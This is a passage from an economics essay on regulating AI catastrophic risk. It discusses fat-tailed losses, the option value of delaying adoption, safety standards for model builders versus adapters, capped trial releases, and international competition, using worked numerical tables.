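These calculations assume a single size of catastrophe, but AI could cause anything from a minor fraud to human extinction. As with nuclear accidents, much of the average loss may come from the rarest and largest events. In the invented example below, each row describes an event ten times as bad as the one above it. The worse event is a hundred times less likely if the distribution has a thin tail, but only five times less likely if it has a fat tail.

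| Loss | Yearly chance, thin tail | Expected loss | Yearly chance, fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million | 2% | $200 million |
| $100 billion | 0.001% | $1 million | 0.4% | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.00001% | $0.1 million | 0.08% | $800 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.0000001% | $0.01 million | 0.016% | $1,600 million |

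The rows below the second contribute about 1 per cent of the total with the thin tail. With the fat tail, the fifth row contributes more than the other four combined, and a sixth would contribute twice as much as the fifth.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that catastrophes tend to have fat tails because we cannot learn from experience how likely events far outside it are. Combining 22 studies of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, Weitzman very roughly estimated a 5 per cent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of warming above 20°C. With fat tails and the kind of risk aversion economists usually assume, the expected loss can be infinite. To get a finite answer, an analyst has to put a limit on how bad the collapse of civilization would be, and the recommended policy depends heavily on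 that limit. Weitzman concluded that a cost-benefit analysis based on thin tails could be badly misleading.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the loss is infinite only if the tail is very fat and the harm to well-being grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition absurdly implies that people would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a one in 10²⁰ chance of destroying the Earth. Societies actually tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also found that past collapses in consumption did not have tails fat enough to produce an infinite loss.

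The reply's more useful point is that the worst outcomes are no reason to adopt a rule that cannot prevent them, however much they add to the expected loss. A regulator therefore needs to know how much a rule would reduce the extreme risks, which is harder to estimate than their size.

The value people place on their lives limits the loss from an AI catastrophe, so the break-even rule still works. But Nordhaus's reassuring evidence comes from past wars and depressions, which are a poor guide to a new technology. Weitzman's advice to include the extreme cases therefore applies especially to AI, and it also applies to the costs of regulation. As Mulligan's estimates for Covid-19 vaccines suggest, a rule that usually does little damage could be extremely costly if it delayed AI that would have stopped a severe pandemic.

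### The value of waiting

The break-even rule assumes that a regulator must decide now, but a regulator can often wait and learn more. Suppose an AI system for running power grids is worth 100 if it is safe and would do irreversible damage of 600 if it is not, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is unsafe. Using it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 on average, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But if waiting a year would reveal whether the system is safe and reduce its benefits by 5, waiting is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 on average, nearly three times as much.

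Waiting is better here because the damage cannot be undone. If the operators could switch off an unsafe system after damage of only 30, using it now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 30 = 87, and waiting would be a mistake.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology whose productivity grows faster than the old one's. If the technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors will be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, may be unable to remove chatbots even if it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning. Each year without a disaster makes one seem a little less likely, so it becomes sensible to use the technology in more sectors, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

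Their example starts with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to appear and costs the sectors using the technology between one and five times what they produce with it. Half of those sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. The table applies their formula, assuming that no disaster happens and that the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year.

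| Years since the start | Remaining chance that it is disastrous | Sectors using it, if it grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using it, if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and then speed up. A more productive technology should eventually spread more slowly, because the disasters it can cause grow with its abilities, and because its benefits grow so fast that a short delay gives up only a small share of the total.

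Acemoglu and Lensman found that private firms would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that vary by sector could correct this, but setting them requires detailed knowledge of the possible damage. A simpler rule would ban the technology until a later date in the sectors where it could do the most harm, and let the other sectors choose whether to adopt it. This resembles the EU's category of high-risk uses.

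The case for slow adoption depends on large damages. Where the possible damage in a sector is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. The model also assumes that society learns about disasters at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) considered the case where people learn about harms by using AI. Faster adoption can then be better, if they can reverse the decision.

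Each assumption is plausible for a different kind of harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but they probably cannot find out how chatbots affect children's learning until many children use them. The first case supports delay until the tests are done, and the second supports limited use with careful measurement.

### Builders and adapters

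A regulator also has to decide whom to regulate. A few companies build general-purpose models, and many others adapt them for tasks such as screening patients. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows how regulating only the companies that adapt models could make products less safe, even though those companies know how people will use them.

In the model, the builder first makes the system safe up to some level, and the adapter then adds more safety. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product. The table shows a simple case in which revenue equals the final safety level and the two companies split that revenue equally.

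| Safety standard | Safety added by builder | Final safety | Builder's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the adapter | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the builder, 1 for the adapter | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety. If the law requires the adapter to reach 0.4, the builder can stop spending on safety, because the adapter has to make up the difference or leave the market. The builder saves money, the adapter's profit almost disappears, and the product is less safe than without the rule. The effect is larger when the builder receives more of the revenue. If the builder receives 80 per cent, a standard of 0.31 on the adapter would reduce safety from 0.5 to 0.31.

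When suitable standards apply to both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. A promise alone could not achieve this. If the builder raised safety to 0.5, the adapter would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised, so the builder would not trust the promise. A legal standard makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

These results require a standard that regulators can measure and enforce, and customers who pay for safety. Both conditions are doubtful for catastrophic risks. Customers will pay for a medical chatbot that gives accurate advice, but they have little reason to pay more for one that is less useful to terrorists. The economic model also leaves out harm to anyone other than customers. It is best read as a reason to regulate builders as well as adapters, and it does not identify the right level for either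 standard.

### Test releases and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) compares taxes on harm with direct control of releases. In its model, a developer can test a system on a limited number of people before deciding whether to release it to everyone. The developer ignores most of the harm to others and is more optimistic about that harm than the rest of society.

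Economists' usual remedy is to charge the developer for any harm it causes, but this can fail if the developer thinks harm is less likely than the regulator does. Suppose a system would earn $50 million and the regulator sees a 10 per cent chance that it causes $1 billion in harm, for an expected harm of $100 million. If the developer puts the chance at 1 per cent, it expects to pay only $10 million and will release the system, even though it knows it would have to pay for all the harm. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because a developer would ignore any harm beyond what it can pay, even if it agreed with the regulator about the risk.

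Taxing the developer in advance for the expected harm would stop this release, but a tax is a poor way to control how many people take part in a trial. At any given tax, an optimistic developer will choose a larger trial than a pessimistic one, and the regulator does not know which kind it faces. Asking developers would not help, because they would pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues found that the regulator can get the best result by capping the number of people in a trial of an AI system, studying the outcome, and then approving or withdrawing the system. If the initial risk is low enough, the regulator should allow a full release immediately. Britain's financial regulator has used a similar approach since 2015, letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 other financial regulators have copied it.

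The approach works less well for catastrophic harms. By the rule of three, a trial of 10,000 people with no serious harm is still compatible with serious harm to three people in every 10,000. A trial cannot detect a harm that appears only when a whole society uses the system, and it will probably miss one that depends on a single determined criminal. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume the developer can withdraw the system completely after the trial. That may be possible for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for one that people have downloaded. They also assume the regulator's estimate of the harm is the right one to use, although they acknowledge that companies may influence regulators.

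In separate work on regulating new technologies, Gans found that liability after the event outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. This may well be true when the harm is moderate and the company can pay for it, but it cannot be true of a disaster that destroys the company, its insurers or the courts.

### The case for light rules now

One argument for light rules is that strict ones would delay AI's benefits, as strict rules delayed those of new drugs and medical implants. Another is that AI's effects are too hard to predict. In a 2023 blog post, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody who saw the first printing presses could have predicted their effects, and that forecasts about AI, including forecasts of extinction, are just as speculative. He concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

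The evidence on lost benefits is good, but most of it comes from products that do limited damage when they fail. The FDA could check most delayed drugs in clinical trials, and doctors could stop prescribing them. Nobody has a comparable trial for a catastrophic risk from AI.

Jones's optimistic case, in which AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, allows a rough comparison. A rule that delayed this by one year would raise each person's chance of dying that year by half a percentage point. The delay would save lives overall only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than that. This would be hard if the whole risk is 1 per cent, but easy if the risk is 10 per cent and a year of safety research could remove a tenth of it. The delay would also be easier to justify if AI's medical gains were smaller, because it would cause fewer deaths, or if future generations were counted,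 because avoiding extinction would be worth more.

Cowen's argument from ignorance is weaker. If nobody can predict the effects of AI, nobody can be confident that the risk is tiny either. In the table of break-even values, even a 0.1 per cent risk justifies spending $100 per person on a measure that removes a hundredth of it. Uncertainty does weaken the case for detailed rules, because a legislator who cannot foresee the danger will probably regulate the wrong thing.

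### Safety, speed and rivals abroad

Governments also worry that strict rules would give another country the lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, argues that giving up safety for speed would not produce a lasting lead, and that a race without safeguards leaves every country more exposed to attacks and accidents. On the first point, it notes that the gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

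The claim that leads are short-lived has some support, although the figures come from one way of ranking models and gaps can widen again. But if rivals are only months behind, one country's caution also gives the world little extra time, since a rival may soon release an equally dangerous model.

Abiri's other claim, that well-designed rules can promote innovation as well as safety, is too strong as a generalization. Regulation increased environmental patents, but patents for medical devices rose when the FDA relaxed its rules, so a safety rule may reduce innovation.

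How much foreign rivals reduce the benefit of a rule depends on where dangerous work would go and how carefully people there would do it. Suppose that developers in each of two countries pose a 0.5 per cent risk of a global catastrophe, and that one country adopts a rule that halves the risk from its own developers. The total risk falls from 1 to 0.75 per cent. If a fifth of the regulated country's work then moves abroad and is done as carefully as it was before the rule, the total is 0.8 per cent, so most of the benefit remains. If the work that moves becomes three times as dangerous as it was before the rule, the total returns to 1 per cent.

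Nobody has measured what share of AI work a safety rule would drive abroad or how dangerous that work would become there. The GDPR studies suggest that a strict law can affect investment, but they cover small technology companies, not the few that build the most capable models.

A country that acts alone also pays the whole cost of a rule whose benefits go mostly to people in other countries. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a calculation that counts only American lives leaves out about 96 per cent of the people a global catastrophe would kill. Each country therefore has an incentive to do too little and leave the cost to others. An international agreement would reduce this problem and the incentive to move work abroad, if countries could check each other's compliance.

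Some preparations make sense whichever side is right. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate now, because they risk locking in bad rules by acting too early and losing the chance to act by waiting too long. Building that capacity could include hiring people who can test models, collecting reports of failures and passing laws that allow a quick response. These steps cost little compared with the losses in the break-even table, and a government can reverse most of them. But a plan to tighten the rules later requires timely warning, and many of the Bank of England's indicators would have given only late warning of the 2008 financial crisis.
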